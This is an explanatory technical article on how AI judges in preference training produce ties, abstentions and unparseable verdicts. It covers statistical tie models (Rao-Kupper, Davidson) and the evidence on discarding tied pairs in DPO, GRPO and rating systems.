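# How to interpret ties and abstentions from AI judges in preference training

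## How AI judges produce ties and what training does with them

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between its responses. A labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the one picked. The original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relied on human labellers. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compared responses using a list of written principles. AI feedback has since become a default in the field, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

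An AI judge is a language model that acts as the labeller, and the policy is the model being trained. The judge may not pick a winner between two responses because it calls them equal, gives them the same score, contradicts itself or declines to answer. The tie rate is the share of compared pairs that end without a ranking, excluding pairs the judge declined. It can rise during training, and developers then have to interpret the increase.

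### From a prompt to a label

Suppose the policy writes two responses to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" Response A explains that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. Response B claims that cold things rise. The developer's software pastes the prompt and both responses into an instruction for the judge. One well-known instruction, which Lambert reprints, comes from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, to disregard the responses' length and order, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a code for A, B or a tie.

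Here the judge ends its output with the code for A. A small program finds the code and stores the training data as a record with three fields: the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (B).

Suppose the policy writes a response C that gives the same correct explanation as A in different words. The judge compares A with C and ends its output with the code for a tie. The record has fields for a chosen and a rejected response, but neither A nor C belongs in the rejected field.

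Some developers ask for a preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Others have used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. These richer labels do not remove the problem because, according to Lambert, developers usually reduce them to chosen and rejected before training starts.

### Why the formulas have no room for a tie

The standard account of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward, a number that stands for its quality, and sets the probability that A beats B to

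$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns one such number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by minimising the following loss, averaged over all the stored records:

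$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the difference (the reward margin) is 1. The predicted chance that A wins is then 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

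Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It compares the policy with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model, and treats as the reward of a response the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has become to write it, times a constant β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{r}_{\text{chosen}} - \hat{r}_{\text{rejected}}), \quad \text{where } \hat{r}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

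Here y is either response, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that response, given the prompt. The formula has the same form as before, a logistic function of a reward margin.

For any margin d, the probability that A wins, σ(d), and the probability that B wins, σ(−d), add up to exactly 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. When the rewards are equal, each response has a one-half chance of winning, and a tie still has none. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that DPO likewise requires every pair in its training data to have a clear winner and a clear loser.

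A developer could store the tied pair anyway and pick the winner at random, but this is risky because the random label would move the model almost twice as hard as a real win. Each record widens the margin d with a force of σ(−d), which is 0.27 for the real win of A over B, at a margin of 1, and 0.50 for the tie between A and C, at a margin of 0. The force never falls to zero, however far apart the two rewards drift.

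Developers have mostly left tied pairs out of training. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta discarded samples with similar responses for Llama 3, and Alibaba sampled several responses for Qwen2 and kept only the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability, but the standard losses do not use those extensions.

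### Where non-decisive verdicts come from

The simplest kind of tie is one the judge declares through an explicit option, as a judgment about the responses. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge answer "no preference", on the grounds that two solutions may both be correct or both be wrong and that forcing a choice between them would add noise.

Many pipelines ask the judge to score each response separately and then subtract the scores, so two responses can tie without the judge ever comparing them. Whether they tie depends heavily on how finely the judge uses its scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. Of 7,000 pairs, 59.8 percent tied. When asked to choose between A, B and tie for the same pairs, the model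 tied only 3.9 percent. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference labels had a preference. The direct question produced a winner in 97.9 percent of these, and that winner was right 78.5 percent of the time, so most of these ties came from asking for separate scores instead of a direct comparison.

Ties also depend on how software reads the score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and most pipelines keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which two responses tie because the most likely score for both is 5 out of 5, although their probability-weighted average scores are 3.84 and 3.31. On a benchmark where every pair has a labelled winner, using the most likely score on a nine-point scale produced ties on 17 percent of pairs with GPT-4o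 as judge and 35 percent with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In about 70 percent of those ties, the average was still higher for the labelled winner. A judge can thus give two responses equal scores but pick a winner when it compares them directly, which *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines as an inconsistency.

Ties can also come from reversals, where the judge changes its choice when the responses are swapped. AI judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so developers often ask twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the first response both times, it has chosen two different winners, and many pipelines record a tie. Some researchers use reversals as a measure of doubt. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that rate search results, reports a "tie rate" of roughly 24 to over 45 percent that consists of such reversals. In about three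 quarters of them, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, so neither answer alone would have suggested a tie. Wang and colleagues show that the result also depends on the software, since the same two answers can yield a tie if the program extracts a winner from each order first, and a win if it averages the probabilities first.

An abstention is a refusal to judge. Unlike a tie, which shows at least that the judge did not separate two responses, an abstention can occur regardless of what the responses are. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Portuguese-language model, describes a test in which Claude, as the judge, refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the response was. The software averaged the scores for the other four, and nothing in the original report showed that two questions had dropped out.

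*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on choosing the more relevant of two passages from a medical corpus about COVID. One Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7 percent of the calls, a Claude Opus model refused 5.1 percent, and the other 23 refused none. The benchmark measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the wording of the instruction changes. It leaves refusals out of the calculation because, if a refusal counted as a third label next to A and B, a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent.

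The last case is output that the software cannot read. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the parser rejected 211 of 612 answers because the judge had wrapped them in unaccepted formatting marks. Under one version of the judging criteria 188 of 306 answers failed, and under a stricter version only 23 of 306 did, so the wording of the instruction alone can greatly change the failure rate. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned correctly formatted but empty answers, which raise no error. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, counts missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid and never as ties.

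### Why one pooled number misleads

Papers differ in how they count reversals. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* counts them as ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* counts each reversal as a win for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, so only "no preference" counts as a tie. The same judge giving the same answers could therefore have a high tie rate under the first convention and a low one under the second.

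Within a single training run, equal scores, refusals and unreadable output change for different reasons, which makes a pooled rate hard to interpret. Equal scores become more common when the scale is coarse or when most responses score near the top of it. Refusals depend on the mix of prompts, so a batch with more medical questions may produce more of them. Unreadable output can increase suddenly after a change to the judge model or the parser. If the pooled rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, any of these could account for the whole increase, and a flat rate could hide a fall in one source and a rise in another. Discarding pairs with unreadable output probably removes a fairly arbitrary part of the data, whereas discarding pairs with refusals removes the sensitive topics first.

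### Groups in place of pairs

Reward models and DPO learn from pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learns from scores. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and a reward model, an automatic checker or an AI judge scores each of them. An AI judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

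$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four responses with scores of 5, 7, 7 and 9 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The tie between the two 7s does no harm, because training still favors the response that scored 9 over the one that scored 5.

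If all four responses score 7, every distance from the average is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations set the advantages to zero in that case. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the training signal that depends on rewards then vanishes entirely, leaving only the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, if the developer uses one. The developer has used compute to generate and judge four responses without learning anything from them. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts.

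Exactly equal scores give every response an advantage of zero, but a near-tie can produce a large advantage. The last response gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the scores are 8, 8, 8 and 9 or 2, 2, 2 and 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the lead. One stray point from an erratic judge therefore counts as much as a large real difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, partly for this reason.

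Silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score, can be very common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examined training on school mathematics with Dr. GRPO, scoring each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the policy had a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, 12.5 percent of groups of four would be all right or all wrong. In 800 logged groups, the share was 69 percent. The paper proves that when prompts differ in difficulty, this share is at least as high as the average success rate alone would predict. The model trained with groups of four solved 28.4 percent of the test problems, and the one trained with groups of eight solved 81.7 percent, although larger groups also give the policy more responses to learn from. These figures do not carry over directly to AI judges, because a right-or-wrong reward produces equal scores more readily than a graded scale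 does.

### Four readings of a rising tie rate

As the policy changes during training, the judge may name a winner less and less often. Developers could interpret this in four ways. The undecided pairs may be noise, in which case developers should discard them and train on the rest. The responses may have become equally good. One response may still be better, but the judge is uncertain which. Or the judge may have stopped discriminating between responses that still differ in quality.

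## Statistical models that give ties a probability

Each of these interpretations depends on why a judge doesn't name a winner. Statisticians studied that question long before language models, because people who taste two coffees or two pork roasts often have no preference between them. This work produced the Rao-Kupper and Davidson extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Both keep a single reward for each response and add one number that controls how common ties are. They make different predictions about how reliable the remaining verdicts become when a judge ties more often.

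### Rao and Kupper's threshold

The Bradley-Terry model can describe how a judge perceives quality. Let d = r_A − r_B be the quality gap between two responses. The judge perceives this gap with random error, so it may look larger, smaller or reversed. The judge picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, however slightly. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the chance of picking A is σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

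Rao and Kupper doubted that judges can act on arbitrarily small perceived differences. When the difference is slight, they wrote, some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" (quoted in Chen and colleagues). *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of such a pair. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average margin between the two across ten reward models was 0.0027.

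Rao and Kupper therefore added an indifference threshold, α. The judge picks A if the perceived gap is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and reports a tie if it falls in between:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The tie takes whatever probability is left. Statisticians usually write the same model with strengths, λ = e^r, and a tie parameter θ = e^α:

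$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \theta \lambda_B}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\lambda_A \lambda_B}{(\lambda_A + \theta \lambda_B)(\lambda_B + \theta \lambda_A)}$$

Here A ∼ B means a tie. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Davidson's fixed odds

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad, adding a pie to the menu may reduce orders of both, but the diner should still order soup twice as often as salad.

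Under Luce's choice axiom, allowing a judge to call a tie must not change the ratio of wins for A to wins for B, which stays at λ_A/λ_B, its value in the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model violates this axiom.

Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The tie probability is then highest when the responses are equally good, and it falls as one pulls ahead. Together the two requirements give

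$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A \lambda_B}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A \lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A \lambda_B}}$$

The tie parameter ν can be zero or any positive number. When it is zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Davidson's formula has a single constant in place of 2ν, so ν = 1 here corresponds to a value of 2 in his notation.

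### One pair under both models

Chen and colleagues, who built variants of DPO based on both models, set θ to 3 and ν to 1 because at those values a judge would tie half the time when two answers are equally good.

Under Rao-Kupper, the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10. The true gap of 1 is just below it, so A wins slightly less than half the time, with probability σ(1 − 1.10) = 0.475. B wins only if the error pushes the perceived gap from 1 to below −1.10, which has probability σ(−2.10) = 0.109. The remaining 0.415 is the probability of a tie.

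In Davidson's model, dividing every term by λ_A gives a weight of 1 to a win for A, e^−1 = 0.368 to a win for B, and 2e^−0.5 = 1.213 to a tie. The weights add up to 2.581, so the probability is 0.387 for a win for A, 0.143 for a win for B, and 0.470 for a tie.

The table adds a more cautious judge, who ties on 80 percent of equally good pairs.

| Model | Ties on equal pairs | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins for A per win for B |
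|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0% | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 50% | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 9 | 80% | 0.232 | 0.729 | 0.039 | 5.91 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 50% | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |
| Davidson, ν = 4 | 80% | 0.161 | 0.780 | 0.059 | 2.72 |

The last column stays at e (2.72) under Davidson however often the judge ties, but under Rao-Kupper it rises with the threshold towards a limit of e² (7.39). It rises because most wrong verdicts come from perceived gaps only slightly on the wrong side of zero, and the threshold turns those into ties first. Going from no threshold to θ = 3 removes 59 percent of the wins for B but only 35 percent of the wins for A, while Davidson's tie option removes 47 percent of each.

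The two models differ in how caution affects accuracy. In the Rao-Kupper model, a more cautious judge gives fewer decisive verdicts, but a larger share of them are right: 81 percent at θ = 3, against 73 percent for a judge that never ties. In Davidson's model, a more cautious judge also gives fewer decisive verdicts, but they are no more accurate. If the Rao-Kupper judge had to pick a winner on its tied pairs and chose whichever option seemed slightly better to it, it would be right 62 percent of the time. Davidson's judge would be right on 73 percent of its tied pairs, the same rate as on the pairs where it did name a winner.

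This difference affects the rewards that a developer estimates. When the true gap is 1, a Bradley-Terry model trained only on decisive verdicts estimates it correctly if the judge follows Davidson's model. If the judge follows the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, the estimate is 1.47, because decisive verdicts favor the better response more often than the true gap implies. Forcing the judge to choose can instead make the estimate too low. Liu and colleagues assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin on pairs they would have called ties. They prove that the estimated gap then shrinks, and their formula gives 0.77 for the same gap and θ. If the judge instead picks the response it faintly perceives as better, its choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly and the estimate is correct.

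The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. In his review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982), one of the two statisticians behind the Bradley-Terry model, found that they give very similar results in applications and called the choice between them a matter of "intuitive appeal". In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) fitted both to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson.

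The models can fit the same verdicts equally well because the rewards are estimated too. With a reward gap of 1.47, Davidson's formula gives probabilities of 0.457 for a win, 0.438 for a tie and 0.105 for a loss, close to what Rao-Kupper gives with a gap of 1. It is therefore hard to tell which model is right from one judge's verdicts on one set of pairs. A better test would be to have the same judge compare the same pairs under instructions that make it more or less likely to call a tie, and check whether the ratio of wins to losses changes.

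### What the tie parameter measures

When two responses are equally good, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson. Bradley describes log θ as, in a sense, a threshold related to the judge's ability to discriminate.

The models fix the spread of the perception error, so the threshold is relative to the judge's own noise. Suppose a judge's errors double in size while it still requires the same perceived gap before naming a winner. Both d and α then halve on the model's scale. The fitted θ falls, and the judge appears less cautious even though the only change is that its perception has become noisier.

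The parameter also depends on how the developer collects verdicts. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave ties far more often when it scored responses separately than when it compared them directly. Even if the two responses in every pair had been equally good, the Rao-Kupper model would need a θ of about 4 to match the tie rate from separate scoring and 1.08 to match the rate from direct comparison.

Differences between judges can be larger still. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had 12 language models compare arguments from a corpus of 13,952 human comparisons, in which ties were rarer than wins for either side. Mistral-7B, a small model, declared a tie in up to 92 percent of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step, which implies a θ of at least 24. Adding worked examples to the prompt reversed the small models' tendency to tie, but made them favour one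 of the two arguments more strongly. The larger models tied less under every prompt and picked the argument labelled A more often than B, so some of their additional decisive verdicts may reflect the labels rather than the arguments.

Position bias alone can create a tie threshold. Bradley describes an extension of the basic model that multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant, which adds a bonus, δ, to the first response on the reward scale. Suppose an AI judge never declares a tie, so a pair counts as tied only when the judge picks different responses in the two orders. With A first, the judge picks A if the perceived gap (A's reward minus B's) is above −δ. With B first, it picks A only if the gap is above δ. If it perceives the same gap both times, A wins twice when the gap is above δ, B wins twice when it is below −δ, and anything in between is a tie. This is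 exactly the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of δ, so the fitted threshold measures the judge's position bias and is unrelated to how readily it declares ties.

Most applications nevertheless use a single constant. Chen and colleagues use one value for every pair in their training data, and Liu and colleagues' reward model has one θ for all prompts and labellers.

### The factored tie model

Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold for ties fits the Chatbot Arena votes badly, because some pairs of chatbots tie much more often than their ratings predict. Their data had 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs, so giving every pair its own threshold would add thousands of parameters that would mostly fit chance variation.

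Their factored tie model is a compromise. For chatbots i and j, the threshold is

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

where g_i is a short list of numbers that the researchers estimate for chatbot i, and φ_i is a list of the same length that they fix in advance using a cosine formula. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of length 10, the model has 1,290 numbers for ties. The same construction works for Davidson's model.

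Ameli and colleagues measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. On the data used for fitting, the error of the Rao-Kupper model fell from 103.5 with one constant to 23.1 with 10 numbers per chatbot and 16.8 with 20. When they fitted the models to 90 percent of the data and predicted the rest, the errors were 67.4, 32.1 and 66.4 respectively. Using 10 numbers per chatbot therefore cut the error on new votes by about half, but with 20, overfitting removed almost all of that improvement.

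This is good evidence that the tendency to tie varies, but it does not explain why, because the cosine values have no meaning of their own. The thresholds also vary by pair of chatbots, whereas a developer with an AI judge would want them to vary by judge, type of prompt and stage of training. The extra numbers affect the predicted ties more than they affect the ranking of the chatbots, since the rankings from all 30 models in the comparison were highly correlated.

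### When the assumptions fail

Both classic models place all responses on one quality scale. Bradley's review gives a small example of judges who do not share a scale. Two tasters each compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons with the first taster, and 7, 5 and 3 with the second. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 make the diets look nearly equal, although the first taster clearly disliked the roast that the second liked best. Something similar can happen when a single AI judge weighs several criteria and one response is more accurate but the other is clearer. In Bradley's experience, the basic model usually fits, and when it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack.

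Averaging across reward models can hide the same problem. Liu and colleagues include another pair of responses, to a question about *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several of the book's themes, and the other rambles about homelessness. The margin averaged 0.0 across the ten reward models, but it varied more between models than it did for the pair about running. Liu and colleagues present the *Oliver Twist* pair as a natural tie, though many readers would probably pick the list.

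The models also require a stable indifference threshold. The best evidence on this comes from human voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. Voters could choose "tie" or "both are bad". The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as new ones, while the share of ties did not change. The threshold seems to have been stable even as voters became harder to satisfy. If "both are bad" votes had been counted as ties, the threshold would have appeared to rise.

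The same votes are also evidence about Luce's axiom. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones, yet in 2024 the stronger chatbot's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. The extra votes must therefore have replaced votes for the stronger and weaker chatbots in proportion, as the axiom requires. This supports Davidson only indirectly, because voters choose "both are bad" based on the quality of the answers, not on the difference between them as with a tie.

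Both models make the chance of a tie depend only on the size of the gap between the two ratings. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested a version of this on 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The gap between two chatbots' ratings hardly predicted draws, though draws were slightly less common in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 1.35 times as likely on those it rated most objective.

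These results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally capable. They are weaker evidence against a model that rates individual responses. A strong and a weak chatbot have very different ratings, but both give the same answer when asked for the capital of France, and the Rao-Kupper model, applied to the answers, would predict a tie.

Ties on hard prompts are harder to explain with a threshold. A judge that cannot follow two long proofs makes large errors in judging their quality. In the Rao-Kupper model, larger errors make ties on close pairs rarer, because the perceived gap falls outside the threshold more often, so the judge would pick winners almost at random. Neither model describes a judge that calls a tie because it recognizes that it cannot follow the proofs.

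## The case for discarding ties

Preference training depends on knowing which answer the judge preferred, and a tie doesn't provide that information. Discarding the pair wastes one judgment, while training on an invented winner may make the policy worse. This argument applies whether both answers were good or the judge couldn't follow either of two proofs, so a developer who discards ties doesn't need to know why the judge failed to name a winner.

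### What current pipelines discard

In 2024, Meta removed weaker preferences as well as ties from the Llama 3 data. It kept only pairs whose chosen response was labeled "significantly better" or "better", according to a passage that Chen and colleagues quote.

Recent pipelines apply similar rules to the scores of AI judges. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes one. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually scores them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers keep a helpfulness pair only if the top score is above 6 and the two scores differ by at least 2. A prompt whose responses score 8, 8 and 7 therefore adds nothing to the training data, even though the judge scored one response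 below the others.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that work with images, also sets a minimum margin, and it requires the chosen response to be basically correct and the rejected one to have a definite flaw. For each prompt, it keeps the four passing pairs with the largest margins.

Such rules can remove most of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on four criteria in a fixed order: whether the model should have answered at all, faithfulness to the supplied text, correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the winner. Only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a winner, and the developers discarded the other 66 percent as ties. When the supplied text does not contain the answer, only the first criterion counts, so two invented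 answers always tie, even if one is much more misleading.

The rating scale also affects how often judges tie. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested 21 automatic evaluators of research ideas. Language models giving whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40 to 60 percent of pairs, while reward models that return decimals tied far less. A developer who discards ties from a judge with a coarse scale could therefore lose half the data for a reason unrelated to the responses, and should probably try a finer scale or a direct comparison first.

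Some pipelines keep ties. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a judge that answers A, B or TIE. Its developers trained it partly on 6,000 examples of ties. On an in-house test set at the online retailer Shopee, it recognized 98.8 percent of ties, compared with 51.2 percent for an ordinary reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each response with a reference answer where one exists. The response earns a reward of 1 if it is better or equal and 0 if it is worse, so a tie counts as a success. This works because the algorithm needs a score for each response rather than a winner and a loser.

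### Near-equal pairs in ordinary DPO

The best direct evidence for discarding ties comes from Chen and colleagues, who added near-equal pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO and labelled one response in each as the winner. For translation, they started with BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, and sampled 32 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each translation against a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a near-equal pair. This gave roughly 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English, with equal numbers of clear and near-equal pairs.

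For summarization, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons had no scores, so they first trained a DPO model on all the data and used its reward margins to measure how close the summaries in each pair were. They treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as near-equal, which gave about 14,000 pairs, or 15 percent of the data. They then used PairRM, a ranking model, to compare the new summaries with human-written ones.

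In all three tests, the best model came from training on clear pairs alone. Adding near-equal pairs kept the policy closer to the reference model, but performance was lower at almost every distance from it. A developer who wants the policy to stay close can get a better result by dropping the near-equal pairs and raising β. The larger training sets still contained every clear pair, so the drop cannot be due to lost data.

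Chen and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the policy that DPO would ideally reach:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is the true probability that a judge prefers y_w. If γ is 0.9 and β is 0.7, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing y_w rather than y_l by 23. If γ is 0.5, it leaves the odds unchanged. Near-equal pairs therefore keep the policy close to its starting point.

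The training records fit this account. Margins on near-equal pairs stayed close to zero. At that margin, each pair pushes the model with about half the maximum force, but the pushes largely cancelled out. Margins on clear pairs also grew less than they did in training without near-equal pairs. On new clear pairs, with β at 0.1, the average margin was 2.4 for the model trained on both kinds and 8.2 for the model trained only on clear pairs.

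The quality of the winners could also be part of the explanation. The winner of a clear pair was the best of 32 translations, but the winner of a near-equal pair could be mediocre. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and that a larger contrast between responses helps mostly because the chosen response tends to be better. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar score margins and found that those with a chosen response scoring 8 or more beat those with one scoring 6 or less by 9.35 points overall. By the same logic, ties between two excellent responses might do less harm than ties between two poor ones, but Chen and colleagues did not separate the two kinds.

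DPO variants with an explicit tie probability avoided the drop on the same data. The harm therefore comes from labeling one response in each tied pair as the winner, and discarding these pairs is one way to prevent it.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue against discarding ties. Their method estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative, and adjusts the loss accordingly. They replaced up to 30 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with pairs whose scores were exactly equal. Without added ties, their model beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 58.3 percent of comparisons. With 30 percent of the pairs replaced, it won 68.5 percent.

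This confirms that ordinary DPO handles ties badly, but the test didn't include a model trained on the data with ties removed. In a separate test on the original data, removing the special treatment of ties lowered the average win rate only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, while removing the treatment of reversed labels lowered it to 51.6 percent. The case against filtering is therefore much stronger for reversed labels, which still contain usable information about which response is better, than for ties.

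### Ratings that ignore draws

Tang and colleagues found a similar benefit from discarding draws declared by human judges. The rating systems they used, such as Elo from chess, treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally able. If one chatbot is 200 Elo points ahead, Elo predicts that it will score 0.76 on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw therefore lowers its rating by 0.26 of the maximum adjustment, slightly more than the 0.24 a win would add. This penalty is a mistake if the two chatbots drew only because the question was easy enough for both to answer correctly.

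The researchers used three sets of votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes in each set were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In one version, they skipped the update after a tie but still predicted ties.

Skipping these updates improved accuracy under all four rating systems, with average relative gains of 0.5 percent for TrueSkill and 3.0 percent for Elo. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. When the researchers skipped the same number of updates at random, average accuracy barely changed, so updating on draws had been making the ratings slightly worse.

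Tang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since draws were more common on the easiest and most objective ones. However, the gains are small and depend on how the rating systems use draws. Draws might be informative in a system that accounted for prompt difficulty.

Discarding ties does not always help. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, using comparisons between pairs of predictions. An automatic judge preferred the prediction closer to the truth and called a tie when both had the same error. The researchers either excluded ties or labelled them 0.5, which pulls the two predictions towards equal probability. With 10,000 labels, neither choice was consistently better across three games and two training methods, and most differences were within the margin of error. This judge's ties were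 always correct, which an AI judge's are not, so the experiment shows only that discarding true ties did little harm in this setting.

### Closely matched chatbots do tie more often

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that closely matched chatbots tie more often, which seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. Lee studied pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. A pair's preference margin was the distance between one chatbot's share of the decisive votes and one half. The correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all pairs and 21.1 percent among those with a margin of 0.1 or less. A high tie rate is therefore evidence that two chatbots are close, and a developer who discards ties loses that evidence.

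Both findings can be true because Tang and colleagues tried to predict single votes, which depend heavily on the prompt and the voter. Lee averaged hundreds of votes for each pair of chatbots, which removed most of the variation between prompts. Even on Lee's figures, a single tie is weak evidence that two chatbots are closely matched, since ties are only about twice as likely between closely matched chatbots as between a typical pair.

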